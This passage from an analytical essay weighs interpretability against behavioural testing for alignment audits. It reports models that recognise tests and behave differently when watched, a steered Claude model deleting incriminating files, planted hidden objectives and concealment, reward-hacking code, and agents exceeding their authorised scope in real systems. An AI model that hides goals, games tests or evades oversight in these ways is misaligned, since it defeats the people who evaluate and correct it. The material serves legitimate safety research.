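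He also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in use can differ, which is more useful in practice than the theorem. Let R be the setting, test or use, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z; R), measured in nats, is 0 if the observations give no clue to the setting and about 0.69 if they reveal it completely. The model can respond to the setting only through what it observes, so

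V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of action. If the observations carry 0.005 nats of information about the setting, the probability of misbehaving can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If they carry none, it cannot differ at all.

Under the formula, a purely behavioural solution is to make tests that look like ordinary use. This is hard because lowering the limit to one percentage point requires reducing the information to 0.00005 nats. Z also includes the task itself. A set of tests made up of temptations to commit fraud is easy to recognise, however natural the wording, because few users present an assistant with such temptations.

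To show that a real language model can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model on roughly 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a refusal label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and a compliance label when they said it was deployed. With the original instructions, it chose the right label for every held-out prompt. He argues that because ordinary fine-tuning produced this switch so easily, training's bias toward simple solutions can't be relied on to rule it out.

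This result is weak evidence about how models turn out in practice, because the training examples explicitly taught the switch. The switch was also fragile. Given paraphrased instructions, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. Rewording the instructions, a black-box method, was enough to reveal that something was wrong.

Santos-Grueiro makes modest claims for white-box tools in most of the work. A tester who also records activations can distinguish two models with identical outputs if their internal states differ systematically. He does not claim that current tools can give guarantees, and he considers it an open problem to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to robust alignment. In his conclusion, however, he calls interpretability a necessary component of any solution, which goes beyond the theorem. Activations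 from a finite number of tests are still finite evidence, and his formula suggests that better behavioural tests could also reduce the problem.

The weights determine what the model would do in every conversation, including untested ones, whereas no number of transcripts can establish this. Someone with the weights has all the information needed to distinguish θ from θ′ and only has to work out what it implies. This is a good reason to think white-box methods could eventually do better, but it doesn't show that they already do.

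### Low prior odds

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that deception was improbable to begin with. If the odds against deception are 10,000 to 1 before the tests, the tests' failure to change those odds is no cause for alarm.

People who give such low odds usually point to how developers make language models. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso thinks that pretraining on human text produces a model that "understands human values fairly innately". Amodei has written that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. A deceptive model would need a lasting aim that conflicts with these values and motivations, an understanding that tests threaten that aim, and enough skill to hide it. Earlier models would probably have some of these traits without the skill, so developers who release models in small steps would have a chance to catch them.

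This is a good argument about current models. It is weaker for the more advanced models in the optimistic scenario, because the odds come from a judgement about training, not from a measurement. Amodei expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do. Greenblatt thinks baseline methods for supervising stronger models with weaker ones have worked better than he expected, but he says a lot starts to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

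Even at long odds, the right decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do. In the earlier decision example, odds of 10,000 to 1 would make the imaginary white-box tool worthless against an ordinary fault, but not against a disaster a hundred times as harmful. People who disagree about the odds can still investigate some of what deception would require. A deceptive model would have to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently as a result, and researchers can check whether current models do either.

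### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness comes in degrees and does not require a plan to deceive. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from sixteen pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues devised in 2025. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction is the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt.

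The researchers then applied the probe to messages from real users and to questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC here is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen real message as more like real use than a randomly chosen test question, so 0.5 would be chance. Random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way. However, real messages and benchmark questions differ in style and subject as well as in purpose, so the probe may be responding partly to style and subject.

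The models' written answers were a poor guide to what the probe detected. Another language model rated the answers for signs of awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The correlation between this rating and the probe's score on the same prompt was below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than for a random direction. A researcher who counted only explicit remarks about testing would therefore conclude that awareness was rare, although the probe could distinguish the two settings fairly well from the models' activations.

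Heidari and colleagues also examined the Olmo models at several stages of training. The distinction was already present after pretraining, and the first stage of fine-tuning made it clearer. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with some sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% before post-training to 6.1% after it. Ordinary post-training can evidently strengthen this awareness without anyone intending it. The study did not measure whether the models behaved better as a result, which is what matters for trusting the tests.

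### Suppressing awareness by steering

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of 100 honeypot scenarios, such as an opportunity to delete evidence of its own misconduct, but in over 80% of them it said that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

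Anthropic's researchers chose fourteen vectors that they suspected of representing evaluation awareness. Ten were components of a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested and one that it is talking to a user. The researchers steered the model away from one vector at a time and reran the scenarios.

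| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, steering away from any of the vectors made the model mention testing less often. For most vectors, the rate of misaligned actions either rose to between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. As a control, steering at the same strength along ten random sparse autoencoder components reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that the model misbehaved merely because steering disturbed its activations.

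In one scenario, the model worked for a company and could destroy incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally it refused firmly and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the vector associated with being tested, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to its good behaviour. But the model deleted the files without any of the deliberation that usually accompanies such an action, so steering may have impaired its reasoning. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the vectors represented ethical behaviour, although none of the contrasting prompts referred to it.

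Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without any steering. In longer simulated conversations, steering away from some vectors made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but did not lead it to pursue harmful aims of its own. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final model. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounted for some but not all of the improvement during training.

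If the model behaved well only because it knew it was being tested, suppressing that awareness should have exposed much more misbehaviour than it did. The results suggest a milder effect, proposed by Anthropic, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its principles. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but a developer who expected the score of 0 out of 100 to hold in real use would have been too confident, possibly by several percentage points.

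Later models show a similar pattern. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an experiment on that model in which suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts but had little effect on other tests. This could mean that the model is easier to misuse in reality than in tests. Or suspecting a test could be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would help it recognise misuse by a real criminal. Mowshowitz also notes that steering may have little effect on awareness the model does not put into words, so the experiment may understate the effect.

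In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always state it. It is now well established that current models can tell tests from real use, which they would need to do to deceive, but the evidence that this ability changes their behaviour much is weak.

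### Whether better tests would have shown the same

Black-box methods had already revealed most of the problem. Sonnet 4.5 said openly that it suspected a test, and the transcripts showed that it rarely misbehaved when it said so. Claude Haiku 4.5's remarks were enough, without evidence from its activations, for Anthropic to withhold the full results of a set of blackmail and murder scenarios. Anthropic said the results did not represent how the model would behave in such situations, in an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

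Steering added value over the tests Anthropic had by providing an estimate of how much the awareness mattered. In the worst case Anthropic found, suppressing it raised misaligned actions by less than ten percentage points. Steering also let Anthropic examine the effect of awareness that the model did not mention. Apollo could only say that awareness might have affected the results.

The steering result may not add value over the best behavioural tests Anthropic could have run. The controls were random vectors and older models, so the experiment does not show how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved in more realistic versions of the same scenarios. Suppose researchers had rewritten the 100 honeypot scenarios until the model took them for ordinary work. If the rate of misaligned actions had then risen to 8%, black-box testing would have given the same answer without any doubt about whether steering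 had impaired the model's reasoning. If the rate had stayed at zero, the steering result would look like an artefact. Anthropic had started on this work by applying a realism filter to the scenarios in its main behavioural audit.

Anthropic says that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world. It wants to see models act in realistic, high-stakes scenarios, and considers building these a central but solvable problem. The main practical lesson it drew from its white-box investigation was that it needed better behavioural tests, which supports the objection more than one might expect.

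But to build a realistic test, developers need to know whether the model takes it for real use. Heidari and colleagues found that a model's written remarks are unreliable evidence of this. Researchers could instead run a probe on the model's activations for each draft of a scenario and discard the drafts that the probe indicates the model recognises as tests. A black-box alternative would be to ask the model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, though that measures whether it can tell them apart when asked, not whether it does so while working. Interpretability seems most useful here for improving behavioural tests. Measuring how much it improves them would require a comparison with the simpler method, which the steering experiments did not make.

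### Behaviour at the end of 2026

The evidence for test success is strong and growing. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. In September, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had the best scores of any so far on this audit. The model was also much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had widened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it admits the testing still has limits.

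A model can have the best overall alignment score and still do worse than its predecessors on a particular test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests in agentic security tests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

Most of this evidence also comes from the developer. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release, but it assessed the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its alignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of another frontier model because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable. There is therefore less independent confirmation of test success than the scores suggest. Each new release also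 needs its own confirmation. By November 2026 Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) called the most powerful model in the world in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5's scores are only indirect evidence about that model.

It is less certain that models behave well in use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. These incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where the agents had instructions to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's assistant misbehaves. But the agents harmed real systems despite good scores on simulated scenarios.

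Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the disclosed incidents made the company less certain. Anthropic kept the new rating for Opus 5.5 despite that model's record scores. A low risk is compatible with the optimistic scenario, but the change shows that Anthropic does not treat its behavioural audit as conclusive evidence of how its models will act outside the audit.

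Anthropic's interpretability analyses provide some evidence about the aims behind such behaviour. They indicated that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it represented the actions as transgressive while taking them. A model that did not recognise a limit might need only clearer instructions, but one that recognises it and continues has probably learned to give the task too much weight. This is a failure of sound aims, though a much less sinister one than deception, because the model was not concealing a goal of its own.

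Behavioural testing has also had a clear success. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The case counts against premise 1 of the objection, because a leading developer had trained a model that did not behave well enough to release. It supports premise 2, because behavioural tests detected the fault and changed the decision before release. However, the flaw was evidently common enough to appear in testing, so the case does not show whether such tests would detect faults that appear once in a million conversations.

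## What white-box tools add to an audit that already has behavioural tests

An alignment audit investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Audits can directly test the objection's fourth premise, that black-box methods do the remaining work as well or with fewer resources. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, give some auditors white-box tools while letting others only question the model, and count how often each group finds the flaw.

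Comparing auditors with and without white-box tools measures the tools' added value only if those without them have at least as many queries and as much computing power and time, and question the model well. A tool may reveal more than a few obvious questions but less than a few well-chosen ones.

### The elicitation confounder

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. If auditors could have discovered a behaviour by questioning the model, a white-box tool may appear to help only because the auditors without it questioned the model poorly.

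*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how the apparent value of interpretability can depend on which behavioural test it is compared with. The researchers trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, and not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because active components related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. An investigator with no access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could write the opening words of the model's replies and try this on many prompts at once.

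Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Suppose an auditor has to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. The auditor has a transcript D of earlier questions and answers, an explanation V that the model gave when asked, and the output W of a white-box tool. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, as well as X. Then

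0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

A white-box tool cannot lower the best achievable accuracy in predicting the model's answer, because an ideal predictor could ignore the tool's output. It can raise that accuracy by at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information between the output and the answer. This quantity measures, in nats, how much information the output adds about the answer beyond the transcript, the explanation and the input.

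To prove this, let η be the probability of a "yes" given what the auditor knows without the tool. The best guess is then right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. The tool changes η to η′, so the gain is the average of |η′ − ½| − |η − ½|, which is at most the average of |η′ − η|. By Pinsker's inequality, |η′ − η| is at most the square root of half the relative entropy between the two predictions. The average relative entropy is the mutual information, so the gain is at most the square root of half the mutual information.

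A gain in accuracy of five percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, and that small amount can be enough. If an auditor has no idea what the model will answer, and the tool moves the probability of a "yes" from 50% to either 55% or 45%, accuracy rises by five points and the tool has supplied almost exactly 0.005 nats.

More information does not always improve the auditor's best guess. Suppose the auditor already puts the probability of a "yes" at 80%, and the tool moves it to 70% or 90%. The tool has supplied about 0.03 nats of information, and the formula's upper limit on the gain is nearly 13 points. The actual gain is zero, because the best guess is "yes" in either case. The objection's third premise is the same point applied to decisions.

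The formula also shows that if the model's explanation is complete and honest, V and X together determine Y, so a white-box tool can supply no further information through W. But real auditors are not ideal predictors, so a tool may help them notice something they would have missed in the transcript, or distract them from something they would have caught.

### Hidden rules with honest and dishonest explanations

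Zhong and colleagues tested how much depends on the model's explanation by fine-tuning 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its brand, year and price, and answers whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. The other scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

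The researchers trained a third of the models to follow the answer with a faithful explanation, which names the facts the rule uses. They trained another third to give a confident but misleading explanation that names only irrelevant facts, and the rest to answer without any explanation.

Every auditor saw a model's answers to the same ten randomly chosen inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it thought the answers followed, and another language model applied that rule to 90 further inputs. Some auditors also received an explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting the audited model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". Others received the output of one white-box tool for the same ten inputs.

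| Information given to the auditor | No explanation trained | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder components | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
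| Examples and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure is the share of the 90 answers that the auditor predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the model's answer is to each part of the input, and relevance patching is a refined version of it. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce at the end, and circuit tracing maps how internal components influence one another.

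When the explanation was faithful, asking for it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. This agrees with the formula but does not quite test it. No auditor had both the explanation and a white-box tool, so the experiment did not measure what a tool adds to a faithful explanation.

When the explanation was absent or misleading, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly three to five points over the examples alone. Auditors who received misleading explanations did slightly worse than auditors with only the examples, and named the irrelevant facts more often than chance. Pando therefore supports using interpretability when a model lies about its reasons.

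The gain looks smaller when compared with another black-box method in the same study. A simple program tried many decision trees and took a majority vote among those that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on the misleading ones, where relevance patching scored almost the same. The program had an unfair advantage because it searched only decision trees, and every rule was one. But its success means the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted, so part of the white-box gain may have made up for weak reasoning about the black-box evidence.

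Extra queries could also replace much of what relevance patching adds. On the models with absent or misleading explanations, relevance patching with only three examples scored about ten points higher than the examples alone. The gap narrowed as the researchers provided more examples, up to 50. White-box access helped most when the auditor could ask few questions, but a developer auditing its own model can usually ask many.

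Most of the white-box tools failed because they detected the wrong thing. In the car scenario, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit-lens scores. Almost half of the variation in the logit-lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens showed that the model was processing a car's brand, for example, but not whether the brand affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the auditor for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, the gain over relevance patching was one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

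### Hidden behaviours in conversation

The flaws in AuditBench are more like those that worry developers. They include flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 such behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using two methods for each. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive replies or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining the two methods at each stage gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

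The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if a judge model marked any of the ten guesses as correct. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, and the investigator made 16 attempts per model with each.

With plain chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did no better when it could also write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue raw text. When a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results, success with these black-box techniques rose to 51.6% for starting the reply, 53.2% for writing the user's message and 58.0% for continuing raw text. These were the three best results of any configuration.

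The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. Among models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by three to four points. These changes nearly cancel out over the whole set, but much of the harm came from steering towards honesty, which cut success to 22.3%. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about three points above plain chat.

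AuditBench is strong evidence that skilful prompting beats these white-box tools as the researchers used them. It is weaker evidence about how the tools would compare on equal budgets. The 25,000-token limit applied to the investigator's own writing but not to its tools' work, and one call to a batch tool could produce 100 replies. The investigator could also give the batch tools a hint about what to look for. It could not do this with the sparse autoencoder, logit lens or activation oracles, which returned results for a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A fairer comparison would let the investigator choose the inputs for every tool and count each tool's work towards the limit.

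The best black-box result also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Having the model continue raw text succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own hidden behaviour may well reproduce some of that material when it continues a text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then strictly trained not to confess, no black-box or white-box tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The objection's fourth premise holds for these models only in the sense that nothing worked well.

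### From a signal to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed useful evidence when tested separately often failed to help the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator didn't use the tools. When it had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used it in two-thirds of attempts. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

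Misleading evidence also distracted the investigator from better questions. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. The same thing happened with a black-box tool, Petri, which runs automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the investigator had summaries of those conversations, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as it did with plain chat, and many of them concerned suspicions from the summaries. It found a concealed concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 when it had no summaries.

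An investigator can have good evidence and still form the wrong hypothesis. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, black-box summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

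A tool's failure in an audit is hard to interpret, because its output may lack useful information or the investigator may have used it badly. Pando helps separate these possibilities by also measuring whether the auditor identified the right facts. On the models without explanations, relevance patching improved that score by 16.8 points, compared with 4.7 points for predicting answers. The auditor often knew which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds. A developer who wants to know what influences a model may find that knowledge useful even if it barely improves predictions.

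A more capable investigator might close some of the gap, but it would probably also ask better questions, so it is unclear whether better investigators would raise or lower the added value of interpretability.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

White-box tools can look better on planted behaviours than they would on natural ones, because planting a behaviour can leave traces in the model. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to keep that subject active inside the model even in unrelated conversations. For example, the models trained to play Taboo may represent their secret word just before they begin any reply. An auditor can then look in the activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the text.

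In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools help when this trick is unavailable. All four had helped develop at least one of the tools they tested. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function for random numbers. In 26 of 30 replies, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

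The researchers then showed the original conversation and a proposed edit to a different AI system, the predictor, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. About half of the edits did. Some predictors could also consult activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The scores below for Gemma are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

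| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model. Letting the predictor use a tool more often or examine more of the text made no difference, and neither did having another AI system try overnight to find better instructions.

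The tools sometimes supplied useful information and sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program that can't generate text as the best basis for a chatbot. The natural language autoencoder's output contained no sign that Gemma recognised this limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what chatbots do would not change the recommendation. In another case, the model had copied a streamer's name from the settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude wrongly that changing the setting would have no effect.

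Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the outputs rarely reveal which feature of the prompt caused a behaviour. They usually mentioned both, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the two in only 3 of the 479 cases where the edit had a real effect. It gave vaguer clues in nearly half of these cases, but adding them to predictions made from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so almost everything useful in them was already visible in the text.

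Researchers sometimes defend such tools as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked each for five possible causes. For every example, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Here too, a black-box method could have suggested much of what was credited to the tool.

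The researchers in the study did not allow the best black-box method, which was to make the edit and see what happened, because it would have revealed the answer. This restriction favoured interpretability, but white-box tools still added nothing to the weaker method of reading the conversation.

In another way the test is strict, because the ban on experiments also excluded steering, and all the behaviours had causes that someone could discover by editing a prompt. Developers most need white-box tools when no such edit exists, for example to learn whether unspoken evaluation awareness influenced a model. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because some facts about a model might be easy to read from its activations even if the causes of its mistakes are not.

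### What a planted flaw can show

With a model organism, researchers can tell whether an auditor has found the flaw. A Pando rule also has an exact answer, so a tool that cannot identify the relevant facts has failed. But the model receives those facts in a short list, and the rule depends on nothing else. A natural flaw may depend on something no auditor has thought to list, such as the tone of a conversation.

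AuditBench's behaviours are less artificial, but models still learned each one directly from thousands of training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to find than flaws that arise from a model's training as a whole. Planting behaviours this way can also introduce other faults. An error in the training data initially led some models to continue past the end of a reply and invent the user's response. The worst affected did so in about two-thirds of replies on a targeted test. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

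In the earlier *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams of human auditors searched for the objective, and three found it. This shows that people can discover a concealed objective without knowing in advance what it is, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. A team also cannot repeat the search once it knows the answer, which is one reason later studies used AI investigators. Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box technique in which the model writes the user's next message. In AuditBench, this technique outperformed every white-box tool once a helper model applied it in batches.

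According to Karvonen and colleagues, looking for concepts absent from the text also works on the models from the 2025 study. They describe the white-box gains in that study and in AuditBench as clear. This is generous for AuditBench, where white-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. But the explanation fits the AuditBench results, since the gains appeared on models trained on documents and not on those trained on demonstrations.

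Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a model organism should also remain similar to an ordinary model in other respects. They examined 80 of the Pando models and found that general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's score. The models' written reasoning on mathematics problems had also become easy to distinguish from the original's, and one model gave no response when asked to explain a decision. They largely avoided this damage by retraining the 80 models to follow the same rules using pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

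The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. This suggests damaged models may partly explain its poor result in Pando. Relevance patching, the tool that had worked best, showed no equally reliable relationship with recovery. Recovery also did not predict whether the model's own explanation would become more useful to an auditor, despite the case of the silent model.

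Such correlations are easy to misread. In the original Pando models, every auditor that used a language model did better on models with better general knowledge. This was true even of auditors that saw only the ten examples and had no other interaction with the audited model, so the model's knowledge could not have helped them. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the difficulty of the rules. Some trees that appeared to use several facts depended on only one, and a simple rule is easier to find, and teaching it does less damage to the model's general knowledge.

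They also planted three biases in medical models. These models were too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor had 15 turns to find the bias, and each use of a white-box tool took up two of them. This comes closer to an equal budget than AuditBench does, because the auditor had to give up questions to use the tool.

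The value of the white-box tools depended on the bias. All three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, helped find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. Questioning alone worked better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often. Biases weren't always easier to find in models that stayed closer to the original. The racial bias was easier to find in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but the gender bias was harder to find in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that it is risky to estimate a tool's added value from one kind of flaw or one way of planting it.

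Experiments with planted flaws are therefore better for ruling out broad claims than for supporting them. AuditBench shows that white-box tools do not reliably improve an audit, and Pando shows that some of them help when a model's explanations are misleading. Neither paper can show how often these tools would find a flaw that arose by accident in a frontier model.

### Auditing a model that has no flaw

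In the optimistic scenario, most models that reach an audit are sound, so the audit's false alarm rate matters most. Success rates on flawed models don't measure it. All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, and an investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones received full credit. Wang and colleagues' auditor could report that a medical model had no bias, but all 163 models they audited were biased.

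Suppose a developer used the best AuditBench method on 100 models, two of which had a hidden flaw. The method would produce 1,000 guesses. At a success rate of 58%, it would probably identify one of the two flaws, and more than 990 of the guesses would be wrong or irrelevant. The developer could test each guess with further prompts, but the benchmark does not count the work this would take.

The study of natural behaviours shows why an evaluation needs both edits that have an effect and edits that don't. Using the natural language autoencoder mostly made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect, without making it better informed. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. Testing only one kind of edit would have made the tool look either successful or harmful, depending on which kind was chosen.

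One remedy is to include models without a planted flaw and penalise auditors for accusing them. This is difficult because a model that nobody has tampered with may still have flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the existing oddities of Llama 3.3 70B, so an investigator could discover a real problem and receive no credit for it. Researchers would have to check each accusation against the model's behaviour before calling it false. They would also need many models. Even if an audit raised no alarms on 59 independently chosen sound models, researchers could be only 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 5%, the rate used in the earlier decision example.

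## Catching rare failures

Premise 2 of the objection, that behavioural evaluation can show a model behaves well, is hardest to defend for rare failures, meaning harmful or unintended behaviour that occurs so rarely that the tests a developer can feasibly run will probably contain no example of it. A popular assistant can still fail this way every day, because the expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully will produce about one harmful answer a day.

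### Where rare failures come from

Some rare failures happen by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Other failures occur only when the input contains something unusual, such as an odd phrase or a particular date, but may then occur every time. Others occur in situations that the tests leave out. An assistant never tested in Welsh could fail in a tenth of its Welsh conversations and still have a perfect test record.

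A model that is aligned in the ordinary sense, meaning that it behaves well in nearly all the situations in which people use it, can still fail by chance, in response to a trigger, or in untested situations. Chance failures are almost unavoidable because the usual formula for token probabilities never makes any of them exactly zero, though developers can exclude the least likely tokens. These failures don't indicate bad aims. Triggered failures may not either, for instance if strange wording confuses the model. But a model that someone has trained to sabotage code after a certain date does not have sound aims, even if it behaves perfectly until then. In untested situations, a model with sound aims could still make mistakes, but it would not misbehave on purpose.

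Rare failures are therefore a reason to keep checking models even in the optimistic scenario. Whether developers need white-box tools for this depends on how much behavioural evidence can reveal about such failures.

### What a clean test record proves

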